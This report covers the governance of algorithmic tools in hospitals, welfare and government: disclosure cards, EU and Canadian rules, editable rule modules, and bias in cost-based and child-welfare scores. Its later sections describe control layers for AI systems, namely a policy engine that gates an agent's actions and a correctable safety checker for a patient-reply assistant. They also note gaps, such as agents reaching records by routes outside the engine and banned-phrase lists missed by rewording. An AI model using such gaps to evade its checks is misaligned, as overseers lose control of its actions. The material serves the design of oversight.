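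The FDA is only a partial substitute. It reviews medical devices, and many of the tools hospitals use fall outside its jurisdiction, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Public summaries of the devices it has cleared often lack details of the study design and the patients. A tool can also be safe and accurate enough for clearance but weigh missed cases against false alarms in a way that a particular hospital would reject.

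### Did anyone open the cards?

The claim that clinicians rarely opened the cards is plausible, because a nurse whose patient's score has just reached the threshold doesn't need 31 facts about how the tool was developed. Doctors may not know how a score works even when it has been published in full. Sarah Meredith's liver doctors could tell her little about the score used to rank her.

The evidence for the claim is weak, though. The proposal said there was "no publicly available evidence" that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. A lack of published evidence doesn't show that nobody had done so, and researchers had less than a year to publish any. Records software logs much of what its users do, so makers could probably have counted how often people opened the cards.

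California's reply has the opposite weakness. It cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. This shows that people want the information, but neither figure measures whether they use it, and many people who value food labels do not read them.

The government had also been inconsistent about who the readers were. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software makers to "show me the source attributes!" But the regulation only required the software to give access to "a limited set of identified users", so whether an ordinary ward nurse could open a card depended on her hospital. If few nurses did, lack of permission may be part of the reason.

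### The readers in the purchasing office

Critics of HTI-5 mostly accept that bedside clinicians were not reading the cards, but say the cards were meant for other readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed their removal, and that some said the real readers were hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams. The Regulatory Review's article, by company founder Michael Craige, makes the same case. These teams needed a standard set of facts to compare suppliers and audit tools already in use. Without one, each hospital must devise its own questions for every tool.

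If this is right, how often people opened the cards is a poor measure of the cards' value. Suppose a hospital has 20 predictive tools that issue many thousands of alerts annually, and its committee reads each tool's card once a year. Clinicians might never open a card, but one of the committee's 20 readings could lead it to switch off a tool on every ward. The critics do not show how many committees used the cards this way, so their account is also plausible but unproven.

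In August 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many said that important information was proprietary and that they relied on the supplier's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. The inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory, so these answers are probably better evidence of the need for cards than of whether they helped.

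The anti-discrimination rule makes removing the cards harder to defend. The rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and the cards covered several of these inputs directly. From 28 December, hospitals will still have this duty, but certification will no longer require makers to give them the information. The government cites the rule as a reason the cards are not needed, but removing them will make the rule harder to follow.

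A hospital can still ask for the same facts in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. It could also ask for facts the cards never included, such as the default threshold and the reason for it. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the maker offers. Voluntary cards, such as those the Coalition for Health AI introduced in 36 health systems in 2025, will help some buyers. But even before the final rule, the health sector was asking the department for support with governance and help evaluating AI tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, June 2026).

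A card is also only the maker's account of its own product. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with a healthcare AI company over allegedly false claims about its products. A hospital therefore needs records of what a tool does, which can prompt questions that no card would. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 58% of them, which raised the total to 84%.

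This could mean that the software was too strict, or that its designers wanted every doubtful request to go to a person, which would be sensible if the review is quick. The percentages alone are not enough to tell which, but a stated reason for the threshold would help. The public has these figures only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit.

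### Europe gives the buyer a reason to read

The American rule required makers to provide cards but did not require hospitals to read them. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both makers and the organisations that deploy their systems. The maker of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that cover its intended purpose, its accuracy and foreseeable risks, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The deploying organisation must follow these instructions, which it could hardly do without someone reading them. It must also monitor the system and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public bodies and some private ones, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

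The information that reveals most about a maker's values is in a technical file, which the Act also requires makers to keep for regulators. The file must state what the system is designed to optimise, how relevant its different parameters are, and what trade-offs the maker made in meeting the Act's technical requirements. This comes much closer to providing what the American cards lacked. But the Act gives the deploying organisation no general right to see the file. A regulator might learn that a maker built a lending tool to avoid defaults even if that meant refusing many reliable borrowers. The bank using the tool has to explain those refusals, but it might know only the tool's overall accuracy.

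These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, no one can check whether organisations read instructions more carefully when the law requires them to act on them.

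### What the government asks for as a buyer

The US government wants more information when it buys AI for itself. An executive order from July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them, so disclosure can make an otherwise forbidden judgement acceptable. A supplier can comply by disclosing documents such as its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question), its test results or its published rulebook.

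The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with guidance telling agencies to obtain an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. That month, the health department proposed ending the requirement for hospital model cards. The two policies can be reconciled, since a government can demand things as a customer that it does not want to impose as a regulator. But the guidance suggests that officials find model cards useful when choosing products themselves.

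The purchasing rules have two large gaps. They cover only language models, so they don't help an agency that buys a statistical score to rank benefit claims. They are also aimed at judgements that developers build in on purpose. All 11 models that Zhao and colleagues tested on medical dilemmas tended to favour justice over the other values on offer, but perhaps nobody at the companies chose that preference. If so, there may be no document recording it, and an agency would have to test for it.

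### Canada's public register

Anyone can read a public register, including the people the tools affect. Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 federal organisations. Each entry includes details such as what the system does, who uses it, who built it, what data it draws on and what results the organisation expects or has seen. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all the entries for what they reveal about decision-making.

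They found four main groups of values: efficiency, accuracy, fairness and safety. The Privy Council Office, for example, uses a service that summarises large amounts of data in real time to speed up decisions. The employment department has a tool that analyses diversity data to help officials deal with employment equity.

Few people object to aims such as speed or safety in themselves. It is harder to judge how much of one to give up for another, and the entries are little help with that. One system checks identity documents for social insurance numbers and verifies them "when certain criteria are met". Criteria that trigger more checks would catch more forgeries but also put more honest applicants through extra checks. An applicant cannot tell from the phrase whether the department gave priority to catching forgeries or to sparing honest applicants.

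The register also contains little about the people who use the tools, although about 86% of the systems are for government employees. The border agency's system for flagging high-risk travellers and goods uses 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing about how officers interpret its flags. An officer might treat a flag as a hint or as an instruction to search the traveller. Entries rarely describe staff training, and many do not mention uncertainty.

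Some omissions may be reasonable. At the time of the study, 44% of the systems were still in development, so their thresholds and training plans may not have existed yet. A border agency also has good reason not to publish exactly what triggers a search. Das and colleagues studied only the register, so they could not tell whether departments had dealt with these matters properly in private.

Other gaps in the register are harder to excuse. Chinook, a tool immigration officials have used in processing visas and study permits, does not appear there under that name. Canada also requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results, but Das and colleagues cite a separate count that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Departments could explain a difficult trade-off more naturally in those assessments than in a short register entry.

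### Which reader each document suits

| Document | Reader it suits best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US source attributes | Hospital purchasing, governance and safety teams | Thresholds, weights and the reasons for them |
| EU instructions for use | Organisations that deploy a tool | What the maker chose to optimise |
| EU technical file | Regulators | Deploying organisations have no general right to see it |
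| US federal purchasing documents | Agency buyers and users of language models | Values that nobody built in on purpose |
| Canadian register | Researchers, journalists and legislators | Decision criteria and how staff use the output |

None of these documents suits a nurse who has to respond to an alert. She needs a sentence or two beside the score, written for the alert threshold her hospital uses. For the Epic index at a high threshold such as 68.3, she would read that most alerts are false alarms and that the tool still misses most cases. She would then not dismiss the tool after a few false alarms or assume that a patient was safe because no alert had gone off.

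Her hospital could write those sentences itself and explain why it accepts that balance. It would first need either performance figures from the maker that its purchasing team had read and understood, or results from testing the tool on its own patients.

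## How does a modular design let an organisation change a tool's rules?

A modular design puts a tool's rules in a norm module, a separate part that people can read and replace, and the rest of the program looks the rules up there. Without such a module, someone who wants to change what a tool does usually has to find the relevant rule in the program and rewrite it, and often only the maker can do that. American hospitals could edit the card that described a predictive tool, but editing it did not change how the tool worked.

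The Duke hospital alert stays silent for six hours after paging staff. A programmer could write the number six into the code that sends pages, and again into the code that shows the nurse when the next page is possible. If the hospital then wanted four hours, someone would have to find and change every copy, and missing one would make the nurse's screen show the wrong time. If both pieces of code look up the number in one file, the hospital only has to change one line.

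An interface is the fixed arrangement between the rules and the program. For the alert, the program reads the length of the silence from the file as a whole number of hours. As long as the interface stays the same, the hospital can change the number and the maker can rewrite the paging software without consulting each other. Software that controls who may open which data has long worked this way. With XACML, a standard language for such rules, administrators can update the rules without modifying the system. In *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025) call this the main benefit of separating the rules from the system.

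Separate rules are also easier to test. The hospital could run last month's scores through the six-hour rule and the four-hour rule and count the extra pages before changing anything on the wards.

The interface also limits what the hospital can change. If the program accepts only a number of hours, the hospital can set the silence to four hours, but it can't set a shorter one for the cardiac ward or end the silence early when a patient's score jumps. The maker has to guess which parts of a rule its customers will want to change, and if it guesses wrong, they have to go back to the maker.

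### Rules as "normware"

*The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* (Sileno, Boer and van Engers, 2018) calls rules in this form normware, by analogy with hardware and software. Normware consists of computational artefacts that specify norms. The file with the six-hour rule is normware, while the program that sends the pages is software.

Sileno and colleagues use a fishing example to defend the distinction between software and normware, though both are computer files. Someone tells a planning program to catch as many fish as possible with as little effort as possible, and the program recommends explosives. It has no bug, since explosives are the best answer to the problem it was given. Someone who takes a longer view has to notice that the plan would destroy the fishery and add a constraint (the normware), after which the planner (the software) finds a different plan.

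On their account, normware is distinguished more by its place in the decision process than by the notation in which people write it. For example, a ban on explosives is useless if the program consults it only after the boat has returned. They also hold that norms guide a system's behaviour but cannot control it. Several sets of norms can coexist in one system and call for different actions, much as the law and a professional code both apply to the same doctor.

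They wrote a position paper and did not build a system, but the term "normware" is still useful in practice because it gives an organisation something specific to request. A hospital that buys an alert could ask who owns the normware, who may edit it and when the program consults it.

### Tax rules that a program can apply

Researchers in the Netherlands have built a prototype tool for civil servants who handle applications from the public, in which the rules determine even the buttons on the screen (Steketee, Verheijen and van Binsbergen, 2025, *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool*). Their example is cancelling municipal taxes for people who cannot afford them, based on Amsterdam's rules. They wrote the rules in eFLINT, a language for writing norms that a computer can apply.

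An eFLINT model contains facts, acts and duties. The facts include the applicant's age, whether they have reached pension age, and the income limits. One line sets a limit:

`+[income limit no retirement partner](1574).`

This is presumably the limit in euros a month for applicants with a partner who are below pension age.

An act is something a person can do that changes the legal situation. The act of granting a request has an actor (the civil servant), a recipient (the applicant), a condition (the applicant's income is no higher than the limit) and a result (the city cancels the tax). The model represents sending the approval letter as a separate, physical action and records that it counts as granting the request, just as raising a hand at an auction counts as making a bid.

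A duty is something one person owes another. When a resident applies, the civil servant acquires a duty to process the application. A modeller can also specify what would violate a duty. In an auction model that van Binsbergen and colleagues use to explain eFLINT, the winning bidder must pay the auctioneer and violates that duty by paying unduly late. The tax model specifies no violation for the duty to process an application, so the tool would not report a breach if a civil servant left one unprocessed for a year. A city could add a deadline, but eFLINT has no clock, so something else would have to record that the time had run out.

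The tool builds its screen for tax cases by querying the reasoner, the program that applies the eFLINT rules, rather than using a fixed form. A numeric fact gets a number box. A yes-or-no fact gets three options (true, false and unknown), because applicants often supply their information in stages. Each physical act gets a button, which is blue if the rules currently permit the act and red if they do not. If a developer adds a reminder letter to the rules, a button for sending it appears.

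Suppose a woman with a partner applies and enters an income of 1,600. This is above the limit of 1,574, so the approval button is red. A developer then raises the limit to 1,650. The condition now holds and the button turns blue, although nobody has changed the act, the screen or the rest of the program. An applicant with an income of 1,700 would still not qualify.

The civil servant can still press a red button, but the tool asks for confirmation and then registers a violation. Van Binsbergen and colleagues argue that software cannot prevent every breach of the law, partly because people interpret the same norm differently and norms can conflict in a particular case. They would rather let violations happen where people can see them and respond. The red button lets the civil servant override a rule, and a city that found many violations of the same rule would have reason to review it.

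When an organisation changes the limit, someone has to decide whether the new limit applies to cases that are already open. The tool keeps each case on the version of the rules under which it began and gives new cases the latest version. Developers can also change a limit for open cases, so a woman who applied in March could benefit from a limit that rose in April. If nobody considers the question, she gets the old limit simply because of how the tool stores its files.

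Developers can add facts, acts and duties to open cases, but renaming or removing existing ones could make the tool malfunction, because its database still contains the old names.

The tool remains a prototype. Verheijen had earlier interviewed seven people at four organisations about what they needed, and she tested the design with users, but no report describes civil servants using it to decide real applications. It still lacks two features the interviewees wanted, which are links from each action to the legal article behind it and a way to simulate rule changes. It also cannot yet require two people to approve a decision. It can show how it reached a result, but Steketee and colleagues admit that the explanation isn't always comprehensible.

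The eFLINT language itself has had wider use. Van Binsbergen and colleagues count 11 software systems that include it. Most were experiments by students, researchers and practitioners, but one is a working service that an industrial partner maintains.

### Adding a local rule

A city that applies a national rule may want to add a condition of its own. It could copy the national text and edit the copy, but it would then have to repeat the edits whenever the national text changed. eFLINT offers extensions instead. An extension names something in the base text and adds a clause to it from a separate file. A city that wanted to limit tax relief to established residents could write something like this:

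`Extend Act grant-request Conditioned by [resident for one year].`

The city's residence requirement is in a separate file, so the base text stays unchanged. If the government issues a new version of the base text, the city can load its own file on top, provided the act still has the same name. If the council drops the requirement, the city deletes the file.

What a local rule can do depends on how the language combines clauses. The rules permit an act only if all its conditions hold, so adding a condition can only make relief harder to get. However, a model can include several ways to establish the same fact, any one of which is enough, so adding another can only make the fact easier to establish.

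The structure of a base text can restrict what a city can add to it, and its drafters could easily overlook this. Suppose the national text lets civil servants grant relief to anyone in hardship, and counts an income below the limit as hardship. A city could add a clause so that people in debt counselling also count as being in hardship. But if the national text puts the income limit directly into the conditions for the act of granting relief, as the Dutch prototype does, no added clause can help someone in debt counselling who earns too much, because the income condition still applies. The city would have to raise the limit for everyone or replace the whole definition of the act.

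Both versions of the national text produce the same result in every case until a city tries to extend them. One version lets cities add more generous rules, while the other lets them add only stricter ones. A government ought to choose between these openly, but here a programmer might make the choice while deciding how to lay out a file.

Extensions also don't ensure that local rules are lawful. If the statute entitles newcomers to relief, the city's residence requirement is unlawful, but the reasoner will still apply it like any other condition.

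### When a statute and a local policy conflict

To handle such conflicts, software needs an order of precedence among the rules. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), who work for the company SuperAgentX AI, propose one in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*. Their system is for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as opening records or moving money. Before an agent acts, a policy engine checks its request against the organisation's rules.

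Each rule can specify who is acting, what they want to do, to what, and under what conditions. It has one of three effects: Allow lets the action proceed, Deny stops it, and Approve requires a person to approve it first. For example, a bank's fraud agent might be allowed to put a temporary hold on a suspicious payment but need a fraud officer's approval to block the account. If no rule matches a request, the engine refuses it.

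If several rules match, the engine compares them in this order:

1. The rule with the highest priority number wins.
2. If priorities are equal, Deny beats Approve and Approve beats Allow.
3. If there is still a tie, the more specific rule wins.
4. If that does not settle it, the engine compares the versions of the rules.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to answer patients' requests for copies of their records. A hypothetical statute gives patients a right to a copy (Allow). The doctors' professional code requires a clinician to check psychiatric notes before the patient receives them (Approve). Hospital policy forbids giving copies to anyone with an unpaid bill (Deny).

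Suppose a patient who owes the hospital money asks for the notes on her broken wrist. The statute allows the request, but the hospital's billing policy denies it. If the hospital has given the statute priority 3, the code priority 2 and its own policy priority 1, the statute prevails and she gets her notes. If all three rules have the same priority, the engine compares their effects instead. Deny takes precedence over Allow, so the billing policy overrides her legal right to the notes.

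Ranking the statute highest seems the obvious solution, but it causes trouble elsewhere. Another patient, who owes nothing, asks for his psychiatric notes. The statute now outranks the professional code, so the agent releases them without a clinician's check. Yet the statute may never have been meant to rule out a quick check. The hospital could instead give the statute and the code the same priority, above its own policy. The three arrangements give these results:

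| Request | Statute, then code, then policy | All rules equal | Statute and code equal, policy below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist notes, unpaid bill | Release | Refuse | Release |
| Psychiatric notes, no debt | Release | Clinician checks first | Clinician checks first |
| Psychiatric notes, unpaid bill | Release | Refuse | Clinician checks first |

Most hospitals would probably want the last arrangement, but only if the law permits the check. A lawyer has to determine whether it does, and the priority numbers are then set to reflect that answer.

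The published design ranks rules first by priority, but the format that Raghav and colleagues give for writing a rule has no field for it. A hospital that followed the format exactly would have to give all its rules equal priority, and its billing policy would override the statute. The company also proposes ready-made packs of rules for particular industries, which an organisation can merge with its own rules. After the merger, the engine does not distinguish the pack's rules from the organisation's. If a pack contains legal requirements, only a priority number would mark them as law.

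The treatment of exceptions may also surprise lawyers, who often let a specific rule override a general one. Here, the engine compares the rules' effects before it checks which rule is more specific. Suppose one rule forbids staff to open personnel files and another, with the same priority, lets payroll officers open them. The prohibition overrides the permission, so payroll officers can't open the files. To give them access, the hospital would have to write the exception into the prohibition or give the exception a higher priority.

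Raghav and colleagues tested a prototype, which made the expected decision in all nine basic tests. Those tests covered matching and the order of effects but not priority, specificity or version. The prototype typically took about 3 milliseconds to decide with 1,000 rules and about 17 with 5,000. On a larger benchmark of 1,400 scenarios from areas such as banking and health care, it was right 94.1% of the time. It therefore made roughly 80 wrong decisions, which is a lot for software meant to apply fixed rules predictably.

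The prototype has no formal method for finding contradictory rules before they cause trouble. With three rules, a hospital can draw up a table like the one above, but with 300 it would need software to search for conflicts. The engine also governs only the requests that reach it. If an agent can get at the records by another route, even the default refusal does not apply.

### A glass box around a model

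The tax tool works because its conditions are clear, such as whether an income is above the limit. A neural network that recommends loans has no line containing an income limit that someone could edit. An organisation can still add a separate checker to hold the network's proposals to a list of norms, but some values, such as the choice of what to predict, remain inside the network.

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a modular design in which a "glass box" sets visible limits on what goes into a model and what comes out. Nobody needs to understand the model itself, which may be a black box. In the first stage, people turn a value such as fairness into specific norms, and then into checks that a computer can carry out. In the second, they monitor whether the system passes those checks.

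One example is a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. Fairness could mean fairness between the bank and the customer, between different customers, or over time. One norm for fairness between the bank and the customer is that the bank should lend if the loan is less than 70% of what the property would fetch in a forced sale, since the bank could then recover its money. Another is that the bank should lend if the monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income, since the mortgage then counts as affordable.

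A customer who expects to earn $4,000 a month applies for a loan with repayments of $1,100 a month. This is 27.5% of her income, so the checker would report a refusal as a breach. If the repayments were $1,300 a month, or 32.5%, the norm would allow the bank to refuse, but the bank could still lend if it thought she could manage them. The norm therefore leaves some decisions to the model.

Writing norms this precisely exposes problems that a general commitment to fairness would hide. As written, either of the two norms alone would oblige the bank to lend, so a customer with a valuable house could demand a loan whose payments took half her income. The bank would have to decide whether customers must satisfy both.

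The norm for fairness between customers has a less obvious flaw. It requires the bank to make the same decision for any two people who are in the same five-year age bracket, whose monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 and whose loans differ by no more than $5,000. If three people of the same age want the same loan and earn $2,900, $2,990 and $3,080, the bank has to treat the first two alike and the last two alike. It therefore has to treat all three alike, although the first and last incomes are $180 apart. With enough applicants in between, someone earning $2,000 a month would have to get the same decision as someone earning $6,000. The bank could avoid this by sorting incomes into fixed bands, but then two people whose incomes are a dollar apart could get different decisions, as happens to patients on either side of Stanford's alert threshold.

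Aler Tubella and colleagues do not claim that their norms are the best ones, and they discuss how a limit can fail when circumstances change. If a bank may charge at most 1.5 times the central bank's interest rate, its maximum is 6% when that rate is 4%. If the central bank cuts its rate to zero, the maximum also falls to zero and the bank has to lend without charging interest.

The checks can also cover inputs. To protect privacy, the bank could accept only the information customers already give the tax agency. A couple expecting a baby would then not have to mention that they plan to work part-time, even though the bank would want to know. Another bank might require more information and lend more freely. Customers could choose between the two banks because both had published their norms.

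The glass box was only a proposal. The paper left its technical implementation to future work, so it could not show how often such a checker would catch an unfair decision or how much it would slow down a bank. The paper did note that some checks take more computation than others. Testing one application against the 30% limit takes a single calculation, but comparing each new decision with every similar one in the bank's history could take too long to be practical.

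### A checker that people can correct

*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) goes further by providing working code and a procedure for correcting its safety checker. It describes a hospital assistant that drafts replies to patients. A separate checker gives each draft a safety score, and an enforcement layer then allows the draft, blocks it or sends it to a person. A draft goes to a person if its score is uncertain or if reviewers have not yet examined enough cases of that kind.

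A team of reviewers, who can be people, programs or both, looks for unsafe drafts that the checker would pass, compares them with the hospital's list of norms and issues corrections to the checker. The model that writes the drafts stays the same, so the hospital does not have to retrain or withdraw the assistant if it gives bad advice about one drug.

The list of norms has a less direct role here than in the glass box. The checker scores each message with a statistical model, which may belong to another company, so it does not use the list itself. Reviewers use the norms to judge doubtful cases, then adjust the checker to match. If a hospital adds a norm, nothing changes for patients until reviewers have applied it to some cases and released a correction. In the Dutch tax tool, by contrast, a new income limit takes effect as soon as the developer saves it.

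Malomgré and Simoens tried this on 15 invented patient messages, each with a draft reply and a proposed next step, such as review by a nurse. There were four norms:

- A clinician must review advice about medication.
- Signs of an emergency require escalation.
- Lab results need context.
- Replies must not contain unsupported phrases about changing medication.

They ran the same cases three times.

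| Version of the checker | Allowed | Blocked | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| After one set of corrections | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After two sets | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The first set blocked replies that recommended a change of medication without good evidence. The second settled the remaining cases, including those about lab results, so no case went to a person at the end. One norm does require a clinician to review medication advice, but the checker can allow a reply because it proposes that review as its next step.

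This is a modest test. The drafts came with the cases, so no language model wrote them during the experiment. The final run also reused the cases the corrections had been made for. The test therefore shows that the parts work together and that corrections take effect, but not how the checker would treat a new message. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge these limits and do not claim clinical validity or safety in real use.

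One kind of correction adds a phrase to a list of banned phrases. A ban on "stop taking your tablets" would miss "you could skip tonight's dose", so reviewers would have to keep finding new wordings to ban.

A second demonstration tested whether corrections cause damage elsewhere. The checker was a learned score for points in a three-dimensional space, and it wrongly gave high scores to many points far from its training examples. After 12 rounds of corrections, none of the known errors on the test grid remained, and the checker still accepted all 783 points it was supposed to accept. The software had reduced or rejected any correction that threatened one of those points. A hospital would want the same protection, so that a correction to stop bad advice about one drug didn't also block good advice about another.

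The record of changes may be the most useful part of the design for an organisation that has to explain its tool's decisions. Each set of corrections comes with the previous version number, the failures that prompted it, the test results and a signature. An inspector could use this record to find out why the assistant blocked a reply in June that it would have sent in May. The operator can also go back to an earlier version. For high-risk uses, the design requires people to approve every set of corrections before release.

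### Can people who do not program edit the rules?

All of these designs need someone to turn a policy into a form that a computer can apply. In most of them that person is a programmer. Van Binsbergen and colleagues say that eFLINT is for software experts and does not suit legal experts. They intend lawyers to use an older notation, FLINT (eFLINT stands for "executable FLINT"). In FLINT, a lawyer fills in a table for each act. One example, about church weddings, lists who may assist, whom the act concerns and the result, a valid marriage. A programmer can then write the same act in eFLINT.

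This gives the lawyer something to read, but she still can't tell whether the code matches her table. The law itself is part of the difficulty, because two lawyers may fill in the table differently. They have to agree on an interpretation and on the facts of a case themselves, after which the computer's assessment is unambiguous.

The Dutch tax administration instead uses RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that computers can process. Steketee and colleagues describe it as understandable to legal experts as well as developers. It can express the complicated calculations in tax law, but people do not use it for powers, rights and duties. The language that does cover what officials owe to applicants needs a programmer.

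The rules in the Unified Policy Architecture are somewhere in between. They contain plain words such as "Deny" and "Employee" among brackets and quotation marks, and a patient manager could probably follow a short one. Raghav and colleagues made readability a design principle but report no test of it with people who write policies. Reading one rule is also much easier than predicting what 50 of them will do together. In the Alignment Flywheel, a norm is a record in the program's code with a description in words, a type and a number for its severity. A doctor could understand the description, but the technical part of the record determines what the software checks. The glass box starts from norms in ordinary language, which the bank's customers could discuss, and engineers then translate them into checks. An organisation could avoid translation by giving a language model its policy as ordinary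 text, but it would then depend on the model to follow that policy.

Some changes should not need a programmer. A maker could put the income limit in a settings form, and a clerk with the right permission could change it from 1,574 to 1,650 without seeing any eFLINT code. A new duty or exception is different because it can interact with the other rules in ways a form would not show.

People who can't read eFLINT code can still check it by writing test cases. A benefits officer might list 30 imaginary applicants and the right decision for each. For example, a couple with an income of 1,500 or exactly 1,574, the limit, should get relief, but a couple with 1,700 should not. Whenever a developer changes the rules, the software runs all 30 cases and reports any decision that differs from the officer's. If a developer accidentally writes "below the limit" instead of "no higher than the limit",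 the test for the couple with 1,574 will fail.

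## Which values can a separate rules module not reach?

An organisation can change an income limit or the length of a silence by editing one line of the rules module, as long as the tool reads the number from there. Other value judgements can't be changed this way. For instance, the choice of what a model predicts affects every weight in the model, so an organisation could rewrite all its rules and still get scores that serve somebody else's aim.

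### A score that measured spending

The clearest case is the American software that chose patients for extra-care programmes by predicting what their care would cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could see the software's inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted, and link them to health records. Outside researchers rarely get such access. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

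The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated removing this gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

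The software predicted costs well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients, so accurate cost predictions underestimated how ill Black patients were.

Editing the rules around this score would have achieved little. The software did not use race, so the hospital could not delete it from the inputs. Moving the cut-off would not have helped much either, because the researchers found the same kind of gap at every cut-off above the middle of the range.

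Human review made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. Doctors could consider any patient in roughly the top half of scores, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%. An extra layer on top of the old score can evidently raise the share substantially, but this layer was a second trained model. A hospital could write a cruder rule, such as adding anyone with five recorded illnesses, but patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer illnesses on record.

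Changing what the model predicted worked better. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same records, each with a different target.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
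| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A health system that mainly wants to control spending has some reason to prefer the first row, and predicting cost was normal in the industry. A system that wants to reach the sickest patients should prefer the third row.

The researchers contacted the maker after finishing their analysis, and the maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the model instead predicted a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the maker then began working on a better model for a future release.

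Disclosure alone would not have fixed the problem, because a hospital that reads "predicted cost" on a model card still needs the maker to retrain the model.

### Three choices in a child welfare score

When someone calls the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report suspected neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child in the report, a model estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years. The tool converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering 5% of the cases in the developers' test data.

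The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, audited the version in use in 2021 with data and weights that the county supplied. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) tests three kinds of design choice and treats each as a policy decision.

One was how to combine the scores of several children. The tool uses the highest. If any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the family is "high risk" and the county must investigate unless a supervisor objects. In the audit's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old, who has the lowest score, but the whole family gets the high-risk label.

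Taking the highest score in a household makes high scores much more common. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of individual cases. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of three children scored that high would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Siblings share many risk factors, so the real increase is smaller. In the county's data, the rule labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also got higher scores than other households of the same size, so family size does not explain the gap. The county had a reason to look beyond the child named in the call, because its staff already had to assess every child in a report.

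The other two choices concerned which facts the model used. Some came from the juvenile probation system, which had records on someone in 27% of Black households and 9% of other households, and some came from public mental health and addiction services. When two cases differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had such a record, the record added as many as three points. The audit also criticised the use of facts that families can never change, such as whether a parent has ever been in the county jail.

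The ACLU retrained the model without these facts and measured how well it still ranked children. The measure, called AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to one who was not. AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737 without the probation data, and by the same amount without the permanent markers. Removing all the disputed facts lowered AUC by less than 0.01.

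Fazelpour explains that there are often many models with nearly the same accuracy, and that they can differ considerably in fairness, so a fairer model does not necessarily predict much worse. If several models predict equally well, someone has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy.

The choices built deepest into a tool do not necessarily matter most. For reports involving five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Retraining without the permanent markers narrowed the gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The way the tool combined scores seems to have mattered more, because individual scores were distributed fairly similarly by race except at the two extremes. A county could change how scores were combined with an editable rule, provided the maker had given the county access to it.

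### The county's reply

The county has not publicly answered the audit point by point, but it has stated its position on some of the main issues. The ACLU asked for comments twice before publication and received none, and in March 2023 a county spokesman did not answer detailed questions about such criticisms, according to ABC 17 News. The county told Fortune (2023) that data related to disabilities can help predict whether a child will be removed. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that officials, responding to earlier research, said workers can always override the tool.

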